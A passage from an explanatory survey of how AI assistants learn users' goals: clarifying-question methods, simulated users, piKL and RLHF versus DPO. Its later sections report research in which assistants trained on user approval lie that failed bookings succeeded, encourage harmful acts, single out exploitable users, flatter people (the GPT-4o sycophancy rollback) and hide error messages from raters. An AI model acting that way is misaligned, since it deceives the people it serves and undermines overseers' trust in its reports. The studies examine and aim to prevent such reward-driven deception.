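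On the factual questions, the gain in quality was smaller. With the small Llama model, REVOIR's answers scored between 0.54 and 0.55 when the first answer was final, compared with 0.54 when the same model reasoned in words about whether to ask. REVOIR could reach this level with about half as many questions, but it used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens, while reasoning in words used 2,600. It also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question whose value depends on a follow-up.

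No published test compares REVOIR with an assistant trained on a reward like CIGAsk's or CLEAT's. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who adapted another method based on the value of information. The adapted method matched SFT on travel planning, at 49.2%, and scored 71.9% at judging whether an instruction needs a question. CLEAT scored much higher on both. Estimating how useful an answer would be seems to help, but a model benefits more from answers if it has also practised using them.

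### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked about unclear requests less often when they reasoned longer before replying. They tested GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and it asked very few questions above the "low" level. Its answers also didn't improve steadily as effort increased. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends.

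Their explanation is that the models spend the extra reasoning on improving the answer rather than on considering whether they need more information. This would fit with how developers train such models, since RL on fully specified problems gives a model plenty of practice at working things out alone but almost none at recognizing when it needs more information. But the experiment doesn't test the effect of training, because it compares effort levels within finished models rather than models trained in different ways.

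Asking fewer questions can be reasonable. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking when users could correct it afterwards, which may be sensible if corrections are easy. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often covered several meanings in one answer. When someone asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named actors from five film and television versions. With some reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, including REVOIR. However, the scoring didn't penalize length if an answer stayed on topic, so it rated long answers higher than many users would.

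### Do 2026 models ask when they should?

How often a model asks depends partly on the software around it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions for a folder or preparing a report from access logs, and wrote six less clear versions of each, in which the goal, background information or restrictions were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its context. Across 20,160 runs, how often the agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models.

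The same models ran in all four harnesses, so the differences between harnesses must come from something other than the models' training. A developer may therefore be able to change how often an assistant asks without retraining it. A low rate of asking in one product is also weak evidence about what the underlying model has learned.

Agents could not be expected to ask about every gap in a request. If nobody mentions that a folder is off limits, for example, the request doesn't look incomplete. Unclear goals reduced task completion by 57 percentage points, although this figure includes runs in which an agent stopped to ask and got no reply. When restrictions were unclear, agents completed nearly as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that respected all the restrictions fell by 73 points. The researchers estimate that answering the agents' questions would mostly help with unfinished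 work and would leave most of these violations in place.

Other tests separate failing to notice a missing detail from failing to ask about it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three agents, one based on GPT-5.4, that search the web and write long research reports. They first examined how three junior researchers had reworded their questions after seeing an agent's first answer. The original questions most often lacked a scope, such as a period or place, followed by exact technical terms and preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from existing benchmark questions or made them vague, for instance by replacing the name of a class of drugs with "pain relievers".

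The agents often failed to notice that something was missing, and even when they noticed, they often went ahead without asking. Their searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the model already knew, and their reports answered the original question less well. The citations supported the claims about as well as before, so checking the sources would not have shown a user that the agent had misunderstood the question.

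In a third study, *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, planning problems in which the user had goals the models couldn't see. None of the models asked about these goals without being told to, but this result is less informative than it seems because the prompt told them to name all the user's goals in a single reply, which left little room for a question. When a second version of the prompt told them to ask first, they identified the goals much better in some of the five types of problem.

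## Where does the simulated user come from, and how much depends on it?

AssistanceZero needed thousands of practice games, and CIGAsk's training could include tens of thousands of conversations. Few people would practise that much with an assistant that is useless at first, so in reward training a program usually plays the user. This user model, πᵁ(a | s, θ), determines which situations the assistant practises in. The assistant also learns from it which goals tend to lead to which actions, and interprets the user's actions accordingly.

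In the wall example, 80% of users pick up a block of the colour they want, so a user who picks up red wants red with probability 0.86. Suppose the developer instead writes an ideal simulated user that picks up the right colour 99% of the time. An assistant trained with this simulated user learns that a user who picks up red wants red with probability 0.99. Asking stops being worthwhile at 0.95, so the assistant places red without asking. This earns about 0.99 on average in training but 0.71 with real users, where asking would have earned 0.9.

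Imitation is better suited to building the user model than to building the assistant. A simulated user is supposed to have access to the goal, so the developer can include the goal in its input during training, and there is no imitation gap.

### Practising with a cloned cook

The best-known early evidence for using human data comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it. Both players earn 20 points per soup. Both also know the goal, but the trained agent doesn't know how its partner will pursue it.

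Some agents learned by self-play, practising with copies of themselves, and others practised within a small group of agents that learned together. For comparison, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and split them randomly in half. They cloned a practice partner from one half and a separate test partner from the other. They then used PPO, an RL algorithm, to train an agent to earn as much as possible with the practice partner.

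The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test partner. With that partner, they struggled to match even a clone used as the agent, and the agent trained by RL with a cloned partner did better than both. In this game, a clone was therefore more useful as a training partner than as the assistant, although the researchers did not test the clone as an assistant for real people.

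Self-play works well in chess because an opponent's mistake only helps a player who planned for a perfect opponent. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can ruin the plan. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected everyone to walk in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

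Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with a clone scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about level with the best of them in the other two. Overall, its advantage over both self-play (p = 0.01) and group training (p < 0.01) was statistically significant.

The effect was weaker than in simulation, perhaps because people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which a clone cannot do. The result also excludes 41 games in which people did nothing, stopped early or mostly tested the agent's limits. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly misses significance (p = 0.06).

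A cloned partner can also cause problems. In most kitchens, agents that practised with a competent clone from the start let it do the cooking, since both players got the points. The researchers solved this by starting with self-play and gradually switching to the clone. They also tried a planning program that predicted its partner's moves exactly. It did well when it had the test partner's true policy, but when it planned with the other clone, it often got stuck in a loop until the game ended.

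### Does the practice partner have to be human-like?

Clones behave more erratically than self-play agents, so an agent that practises with a clone encounters a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that this variety might explain their result, rather than the clone's resemblance to people.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to work with people using only a variety of simulated partners. They first trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each one untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained. The new agent then practised with all 96 versions. In a study with 114 people, it scored significantly higher than an agent that had practised with a clone of human players, and people preferred it.

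When the new agent practised with weaker partners as well as fully trained ones, it and a cloned test partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when it practised only with fully trained partners. However, the researchers had only five recorded games per kitchen for building the clones, and they divided these between a practice clone and a test clone.

All 96 partners had the same goal, the highest score, which is a serious limitation when training an assistant that has to infer goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who disliked onions and cooked only with tomatoes. An agent trained by this method ignored the person's choices and added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless, presumably because it had never practised with anyone who had such a preference.

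Later work again favoured human data. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches with real players and found human data highly effective, especially in a new, more complex kitchen. It also addressed the problem that one clone used for everybody reproduces only part of the variety in how people play.

One method trains a network to compress a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, that describes how the player plays. Another network learns to predict the player's actions from z and the game so far. Sampling a new z for each practice game gives the agent a new partner, and RL trains the agent to do well on average across these partners. This improved results with real players whether the recordings came from people or from simulated agents. If a few human recordings are available, the developer can also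 sample z mainly from values typical of human players.

### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight user models for their Minecraft task. Two learned to build purely from reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were clones, fitted to nine recordings of people building alone, nine of people building with a helper, or all 18. The last three used piKL, which starts from a clone and searches for actions that earn more reward.

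The table shows both reward-driven models and, for the other two models, the versions that used all 18 recordings. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to a person's actual next action, so lower is better.

| User model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | House completed in 3 minutes | In 10 minutes | In 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
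| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

Assuming natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means the clone typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 15%. AlphaZero typically gave it about 0.1%, and PPO about 0.0005%. The PPO model's training included a term that kept its actions partly random, to approximate a common theory that people usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes. This randomness evidently did not make an efficient builder behave like a person.

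The clone predicted people best but built far more slowly than they did, probably because its small errors compounded. It also predicted better with memory than without (1.89 versus 2.13, where lower is better). Memory may help because earlier moves show whether a player is a novice or an expert, even though in theory the user's policy needs only the current state and the goal.

### How piKL stays close to people

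Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL for games such as chess and Diplomacy. If τ is the cloned policy, the method looks for the policy π with the largest value of

E[ reward ] − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with cloned people in place of the starting model. For a single choice, the best policy is

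π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

where Q(a) is the expected reward for action a. Suppose a cloned builder is equally likely to place a correct block or wander off, and placing the block is worth one point more. With λ = 1, the probability of placing it rises from 50% to 73%. With λ = 0.2 it rises to 99%, and with λ = 5 only to 55%. An action that the clone never takes keeps a probability of zero, however much it would earn.

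In Minecraft, piKL gets approximately this effect by using the clone's probabilities to guide a tree search like AssistanceZero's. A setting, c, controls how strongly the probabilities guide the search. With c = 10, the simulated builder finished 39% of a house in three minutes, well ahead of real people, and it became worse at predicting people building alone, with cross-entropy rising to 2.28. With c = 50, it predicted them almost as well as the clone, with a cross-entropy of 1.91, but finished only 21% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues chose c = 30, so the match with people's speed is partly a result of tuning, though a single setting would be unlikely to match the whole 20-minute curve by luck.

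In chess and Go, the search made the model both stronger and more human-like. A clone of fairly strong chess players (rated about 1900) predicted 53.2% of such players' moves, and adding search raised this to 54.3%. At some settings, the version with search won over 90% of games against the clone and still predicted human moves better. The improvement in prediction was larger for stronger players, who probably plan further ahead.

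Search made prediction slightly worse in Minecraft, perhaps partly because the Minecraft version plans as though the assistant will do nothing. piKL's cross-entropy is 0.09 higher than the clone's for people building alone and 0.21 higher for people with a helper, which fits that explanation.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight user models, then tested each assistant with all eight, playing 100 games per pairing. Assistants trained with piKL users generally did best, both in how much of the house got built and in how much work they saved the user. Those trained with the two reward-driven users did worst.

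So the clone, which predicted people most accurately, was not the best model to train an assistant with. The simulated user's competence also seems to matter, perhaps because a user that builds too slowly distorts what the assistant learns about which help is worth giving. But this ranking comes entirely from simulated users. Of these eight assistants, only the one trained with the piKL user in the table later worked with real people.

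### Simulated users who chat

For language models, the easiest way to get a simulated user is to give an existing chat model a goal and tell it to act like a person. The alternative is to fine-tune a model on messages that real users wrote, which is behaviour cloning of the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares the assistants that result from each approach.

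Their setup is close to the chat version of an assistance game that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. The simulated user is given the goal, and the assistant receives only the conversation. Two other language models, also given the goal, score the whole conversation after up to five exchanges. The researchers changed only the simulated user, keeping the same initial 3-billion-parameter assistant, RL method and scoring models. The fine-tuned user was trained on WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT.

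The researchers tested the trained assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations from real users, with language models as judges. They also had 283 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. People chose the response they preferred at each turn, for at least five turns. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the one the researchers started from.

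| Simulated user in training | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, with real opening messages | 59.9% | – |
| Prompted, with varied personalities | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Real people showed no detectable preference between the original assistant and the one trained with the basic prompted user. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original, and chose it over the one trained with the basic prompted user 57.3% of the time. People did not try the assistants trained with the improved prompted users, and those assistants might have done better. The study measured which response people liked at each turn, so it doesn't show whether these assistants asked better questions or produced a final text closer to what the person wanted.

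The advantage on WildBench was largest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, role play and editing. The difference was not significant in maths and coding, where success depends less on the user's wishes.

Prompted users tend to write clear, cooperative messages, while real people leave things out and rephrase requests confusingly. An assistant trained with prompted users therefore gets little practice at inferring what someone left unsaid. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter prompted user with a newer, more capable 32-billion-parameter model brought no significant gain, but enlarging the fine-tuned user from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate on WildBench from 67.9% to 75.0%.

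Testing an assistant with the same simulator it trained with can hide the problem. When tested with the basic prompted user, the assistant trained with that user scored 88.5 out of 100, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7. When tested with the fine-tuned user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5 respectively. Much of the research on clarifying questions relies on prompted users, such as the prompted GPT-4o in CIGAsk, so assistants trained this way might ask real people less useful questions than their scores suggest.

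### Staying on task and complaining when it matters

Fine-tuned simulated users have a different weakness, which is that they stray from the goal the developer gave them or end the conversation before mentioning everything they want. A reward based on that goal then penalises the assistant for missing something it had no way to know. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fine-tuning a model on real users' messages and then training it with RL. Like piKL, the method rewards progress towards the goal while keeping the behaviour human-like.

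The method replaces the KL penalty with a detector trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones. The simulated user earns reward for mentioning all its requirements, ending the conversation at the right time and being classified as real. When the detector was fixed, the simulated user learned within 75 training steps to write much longer messages over fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps.

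The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations for 46.2% of goals, compared with 14.1% for the fine-tuned user from Suh and colleagues. A valid conversation had to cover at least 80% of the requirements and fool at least one of three detectors. The best prompted model, GPT-5.6-Sol, passed this lenient detector test in only 10.2% of conversations. These figures measure the simulated user and don't show that an assistant would learn more from it.

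A simulated user should also object when a real one would. *Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulated user hides the assistant's failure if it accepts an answer that breaks a requirement it has already stated. The assistant also gets no practice at recovering from the mistake. The paper's method specifies what kind of message the simulated user should send next, such as one that supplies information, corrects the assistant or accepts the answer, and lets it choose the words. The simulated user followed these instructions 86.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a prompted GPT-4o. A developer could use this method to make sure that an assistant gets enough corrections in training.

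Real users don't always say when they are dissatisfied. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label about 239,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 14% criticised the assistant's last answer and about 1% praised it. The researchers then trained simulated users to write a private assessment of each answer, including a rating from 1 to 5, before replying.

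The simulated users' ratings can serve as the reward for training an assistant. According to Naous and colleagues, this worked about as well as using separate judges and more than halved the computation. They also found that fine-tuned simulated users trained better assistants than prompted ones did, in agreement with Suh and colleagues. But the simulated users learned from ratings supplied by Gemini, so those ratings reflect a language model's guess at what people thought.

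### People who act to inform the assistant

Even a perfect model of people working alone can be wrong about people who know an assistant is watching. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that what is best for a person working alone is not always best when a robot is learning from them. In their example with paperclips and staples, the best action differs between the two cases for a range of preferences.

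If a paperclip is worth v to the person and a staple is worth 1 − v, starting with two paperclips yields a total value of 92v, and starting with one of each yields 51. One of each is therefore better than two paperclips when v is below 51/92, or about 0.55. By symmetry, it is better than two staples when v is above about 0.45, so the person should make one of each when v is between these values. Someone working alone would have a reason to do this only if v were exactly 0.5.

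A robot that expects people to act as if alone would take one of each as a sign of complete indifference. This does no harm here, because making equal numbers of both is still the right response. In the block-building game from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the same assumption leaves a user who wants shape A with no way to correct the robot whenever the robot initially gives A a probability below 1/3. Assuming that people choose their moves more carefully doesn't help, because a block to the side and a block on top would still be equally good for shape B.

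The opposite assumption, that users act to inform the robot, has risks too. Suppose one user in four wants A, and a robot making this assumption takes a block to the side as proof of A and a block on top as proof of B. The table shows how often users get the shape they want.

| What the robot assumes | Users really act as if alone | Users really act to inform |
|---|---|---|
| Users act as if alone | 75% | 75% |
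| Users act to inform | 62.5% | 100% |

The robot in the bottom row makes mistakes when someone who wants B puts a block to the side without intending it as a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised concerns about this sort of error. They reply that a robot that looks for deliberate signals gives people more control, even if its model of them is wrong. In this game, a user who wants B can learn to put the block on top, but a user who wants A can do nothing to change the other robot's behaviour. The choice of assumption matters only when the initial probability of A is 1/3 or less, because above that both robots respond to the user's move in the same way.

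Researchers can measure how much people change their behaviour for an assistant. In the Minecraft data, the clone fitted to people building alone had a cross-entropy of 2.15 when predicting people with a helper, only slightly worse than the 2.06 of the clone fitted to people with a helper. The clone fitted to both sets did best, at 1.99, so adding the recordings of people building alone helped, even though they had no helper. However, these players had little time to learn what their helper would pick up on, and nine games may be too few to reveal much teaching.

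People's behaviour may also change as the assistant improves. Carroll and colleagues suggested recording people with each new version of the agent and refitting the clone. For chat, Suh and colleagues had fine-tuned their simulated user only on conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They therefore fitted a second simulated user, used only for testing, to conversations with different assistants from a different period. With this test user, the assistant trained with the original fine-tuned user scored 82.8, while the best assistant trained with prompted users scored 76.8.

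## What goes wrong when the reward is learned from users' judgements?

RLHF fits a reward model to people's comparisons, then uses it to train the assistant with RL. This usually produces a better assistant than training on the comparisons directly, as DPO does. That is surprising, because the reward model contains no information about people's wishes beyond what was in the comparisons, and the responses that the assistant tries during RL add no new human judgements.

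Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, first showed that the puzzle is a real one. Suppose RL starts from a policy that gives every response the same probability, and β, the price of moving away from it, is 1. The best policy for a reward r is then

π(y | x) = exp( r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that

log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

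The predicted choice between two responses depends only on this difference, so a reward model and its best policy fit the human comparisons equally well. If the available reward models and policies can express the same preferences, both routes lead to the same policy.

### Why judging first can help

In practice, the direct and indirect routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained language models to write short summaries, using the same human comparisons, starting model and optimiser (DPO) for both routes. On the direct route, the language model learned from the human comparisons. On the indirect route, a reward model fitted to those comparisons ranked 25 new summaries of each text, and the language model learned from the best and worst. The indirect route's win rate, judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers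 used fewer comparisons. They then looked for evidence against five explanations for the gap.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A model learns more from its own responses | The labels for those responses come from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons |
| Direct training strays too far from the starting model | Both routes used the same penalty for moving away |
| The detour is easier to optimise | Both routes used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the data labelled by the reward model barely helped |
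| Reward models can learn from more varied data | The detour still helped when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | They were also more accurate on familiar ones, which needs an explanation of its own |

Swamy and colleagues argue that these factors, which they don't claim to have ruled out, aren't the full explanation. They support the explanation that judging a response can be easier to learn than producing one, which researchers call a generation–verification gap. For example, a short rule is enough to check a completed sudoku, but solving one takes a search. If a simple rule also separates good summaries from bad ones, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons. RL then has to consider only the policies that are best under some simple rule, instead of choosing among all policies as direct training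 does.

If learning a reward model first helps because judging a summary is easier than writing one, a small reward model should be good enough. One much smaller than the language model did pick out summaries about as well as one of the same size. The advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. With summaries of only two words, it shrank to about one percentage point. There was no advantage in another test, where the reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in one particular human summary. A judge would have to know that human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out, so judging is no easier than writing.

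These experiments compare two ways of using preferences, not RL with behaviour cloning. For imitation, *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a theorem about demonstrators who solve the same task in different ways. With n demonstrations, the imitator's loss shrinks no faster than 1/√n, while the error of a learned judge shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the imitator's loss by a factor of 10 at most and the judge's error by a factor of 100. Larger models may benefit more from training on judgements. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses pairwise judgements to train models on tasks without checkable answers, and the win rate over the starting model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF, which learns a reward first, can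 need far fewer comparisons than DPO when the true reward is sparse, but that either method can do better when the models can't represent the truth.

DPO uses the language model's own probabilities as scores, and these rank responses less accurately than a separate reward model does. Swamy and colleagues explain this by saying that the language model has to learn the harder job of writing, but Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that it doesn't. They trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. It distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases but could not produce a single correct route. They also found that DPO's scores depend too much on particular words, so raising the score of one response may not raise the score of a paraphrase. The tests with two-word summaries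 and ROUGE-L still support Swamy and colleagues' explanation, but the difference in accuracy may have another cause.

### Judging without knowing the goal

A user who wants a blue wall can judge a finished one at a glance. The reward model in standard RLHF can't, because it has no input for the user's goal. Suppose many users ask for a wall and compare a red one with a blue one. Since 60% choose red, the reward model learns

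r(red) − r(blue) = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

With β = 1 and a starting policy that picks either colour equally often, RL produces an assistant that places red 60% of the time and blue 40% of the time. Imitating people who know their colour gives the same split. A lower β moves the assistant towards always placing red, which earns 0.2. Collecting more comparisons would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

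So judging is easier than producing only for someone who knows the goal. The closest evidence is the ROUGE-L test, whose reward depended on a human summary hidden from both models, although the test was not designed to study hidden goals. The reward model's task becomes easy again once the conversation contains the user's answer to a question about colour, because the model can then learn the simple rule that the wall should match what the user said.

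### Rating a reply before anyone has answered it

Comparisons of single replies can teach an assistant not to ask clarifying questions. Suppose 60% of users want a red block and 40% want a blue one. Each user compares a red block with the question "which colour?" and knows how both would turn out. Users who want red prefer the block, which earns 1 instead of 0.9. Users who want blue prefer the question, which earns 0.9 instead of −1. If everyone picks the better option, the block wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. This happens even though asking earns 0.9 on average and the red block earns 0.2, because the comparisons don't record how much better one option is than the other.

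Real raters usually have even less information, because they don't see what would follow a clarifying question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters therefore prefer a complete answer that presumes too much, though they did not measure this. They instead rate a reply by what happens later. For each ambiguous question, they simulate several users who each want a different answer. Each user replies to the assistant's clarifying question, and the assistant then gives a final answer. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored the same way and wins any tie, which discourages needless questions. In the wall example, asking would score 100% and placing red 60%.

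The researchers trained three small models on factual questions and compared their method with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answers match what the different users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
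| SFT to ask | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| SFT to ask, then single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| SFT to ask, then ratings by later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Rating replies by the turns that followed led to clearly better questions. But every model in the last three rows always asks a question, so the reward model only ranked questions against each other, and the table can't show whether ratings of single replies favour guessing over asking.

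Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version asked 56% of the time, and its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 52.1% expected by chance. It was better at recognising when its direct answer would be right (61.9% against 55.4%). Rating by later turns therefore taught the models much more about what to ask than about when a request was ambiguous.

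### When the assistant learns to win approval

When an assistant is trained on thumbs-up ratings, its reward is the user's approval. Users know what they wanted, so their approval is some evidence that the assistant met their goal. But misleading or flattering users can be an easier way to get approval than helping them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that an assistant trained on users' ratings can learn to deceive users and encourage them to do harmful things. They repeatedly trained a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the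 booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and the assistant learned to give it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second task easy to exploit. The assistant learned to recognise these users from cues in their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its intent inference works as designed but serves the wrong reward, because the assistant uses the history to work out what kind of person it is talking to and then does whatever that person will approve of. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target this way because the model usually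 knows nothing about them.

Neither of the two remedies tested was reliable. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect. When 2% of users were exploitable, standard tests for sycophancy (flattering users or endorsing their mistakes) and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

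All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. They concede that the feedback was unrealistic in one task, where a harmful choice led to a good experience and then to better ratings. But their warning would still apply if only a small minority of real users rewarded this kind of behaviour.

In a milder case with real users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had started to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Small trials with users had looked good. Before release, some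 expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' positive reaction. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and several changes went into the update together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward. Theory gives a clearer idea of when such a reward makes sycophancy worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when a user states a false belief and the assistant can agree or correct it. In the simplest case, every agreeing response scores Δ more than every correction. RL then multiplies the odds of agreeing by

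exp(Δ / β)

A model that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree 54% of the time afterwards with Δ = 1 and β = 1, and 98% of the time with Δ = 1 and β = 0.2. If corrections score higher, Δ is negative and the same training makes sycophancy rarer. When scores vary within each group, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

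In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that learned rewards often favoured agreement. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes another way sycophancy can arise, in which the learner has only a single scale from honesty to agreement. If the feedback favours agreement, the learner can't learn that people also value honesty.

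Other recent evidence is more reassuring. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users sometimes rate conversations favourably even when they could undermine the users' own judgement or control. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts designed to provoke such conversations. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither reduced the problem nor increased it substantially. So optimising a learned reward doesn't necessarily make a model more manipulative, but training the reward model to favour honesty may not fix the problem.

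### Rewarding what the rater can see

The lie about the booking worked because the user could see the assistant's message but not the error. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this situation in general. If o is what a rater sees of a full sequence of events s, the rater judges it by

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

where G(s′) is the true value of a sequence s′ and B(s′ | o) is the probability the rater gives to it after seeing o. Standard RLHF therefore trains the assistant to maximise how good things look to the rater.

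In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 if the error message is visible and −2 if the assistant hides it. A rater who sees the error message gives −1. A rater who sees an empty log assigns probability p to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the assistant did nothing, which is worth 0. The empty log therefore gets −2p, so if p is below 1/2, hiding the failure gets a higher rating than showing it.

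Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message, so a suspicious rater assumes the assistant skipped it. The assistant learns to print a long log as proof, although the user would prefer not to read it. Lang and colleagues proved a general result about policies that are optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal. Compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not choose, such a policy must make raters overestimate its results more, give up real value so that they underestimate its results less, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The problem also affects DPO, which learns from the same judgements.

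One remedy is to include the rater's limited view in the reward model. In four small tests where standard RLHF failed, this remedy produced the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It also requires the developer to know what raters believe about the things they can't see. Even then, the true reward sometimes can't be worked out from the judgements. If a successful installation looks the same to the rater with or without hidden errors, the developer can't learn from the rater's comparisons how much the rater objects to hiding them.

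Laidlaw and colleagues warned that a reward that measures the right thing but credits only the assistant's share can encourage the assistant to obstruct the user. Suppose the user and the assistant would each lay five blocks of a ten-block wall. The assistant would earn 5, but it would earn 10 if it kept the user from building and laid every block itself. A shared reward would be 10 either way, so it gives the assistant no reason to interfere. The researchers observed no obstruction, but the assistant they trained on only its own share built too little to test the idea.

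### Is imitation safer?

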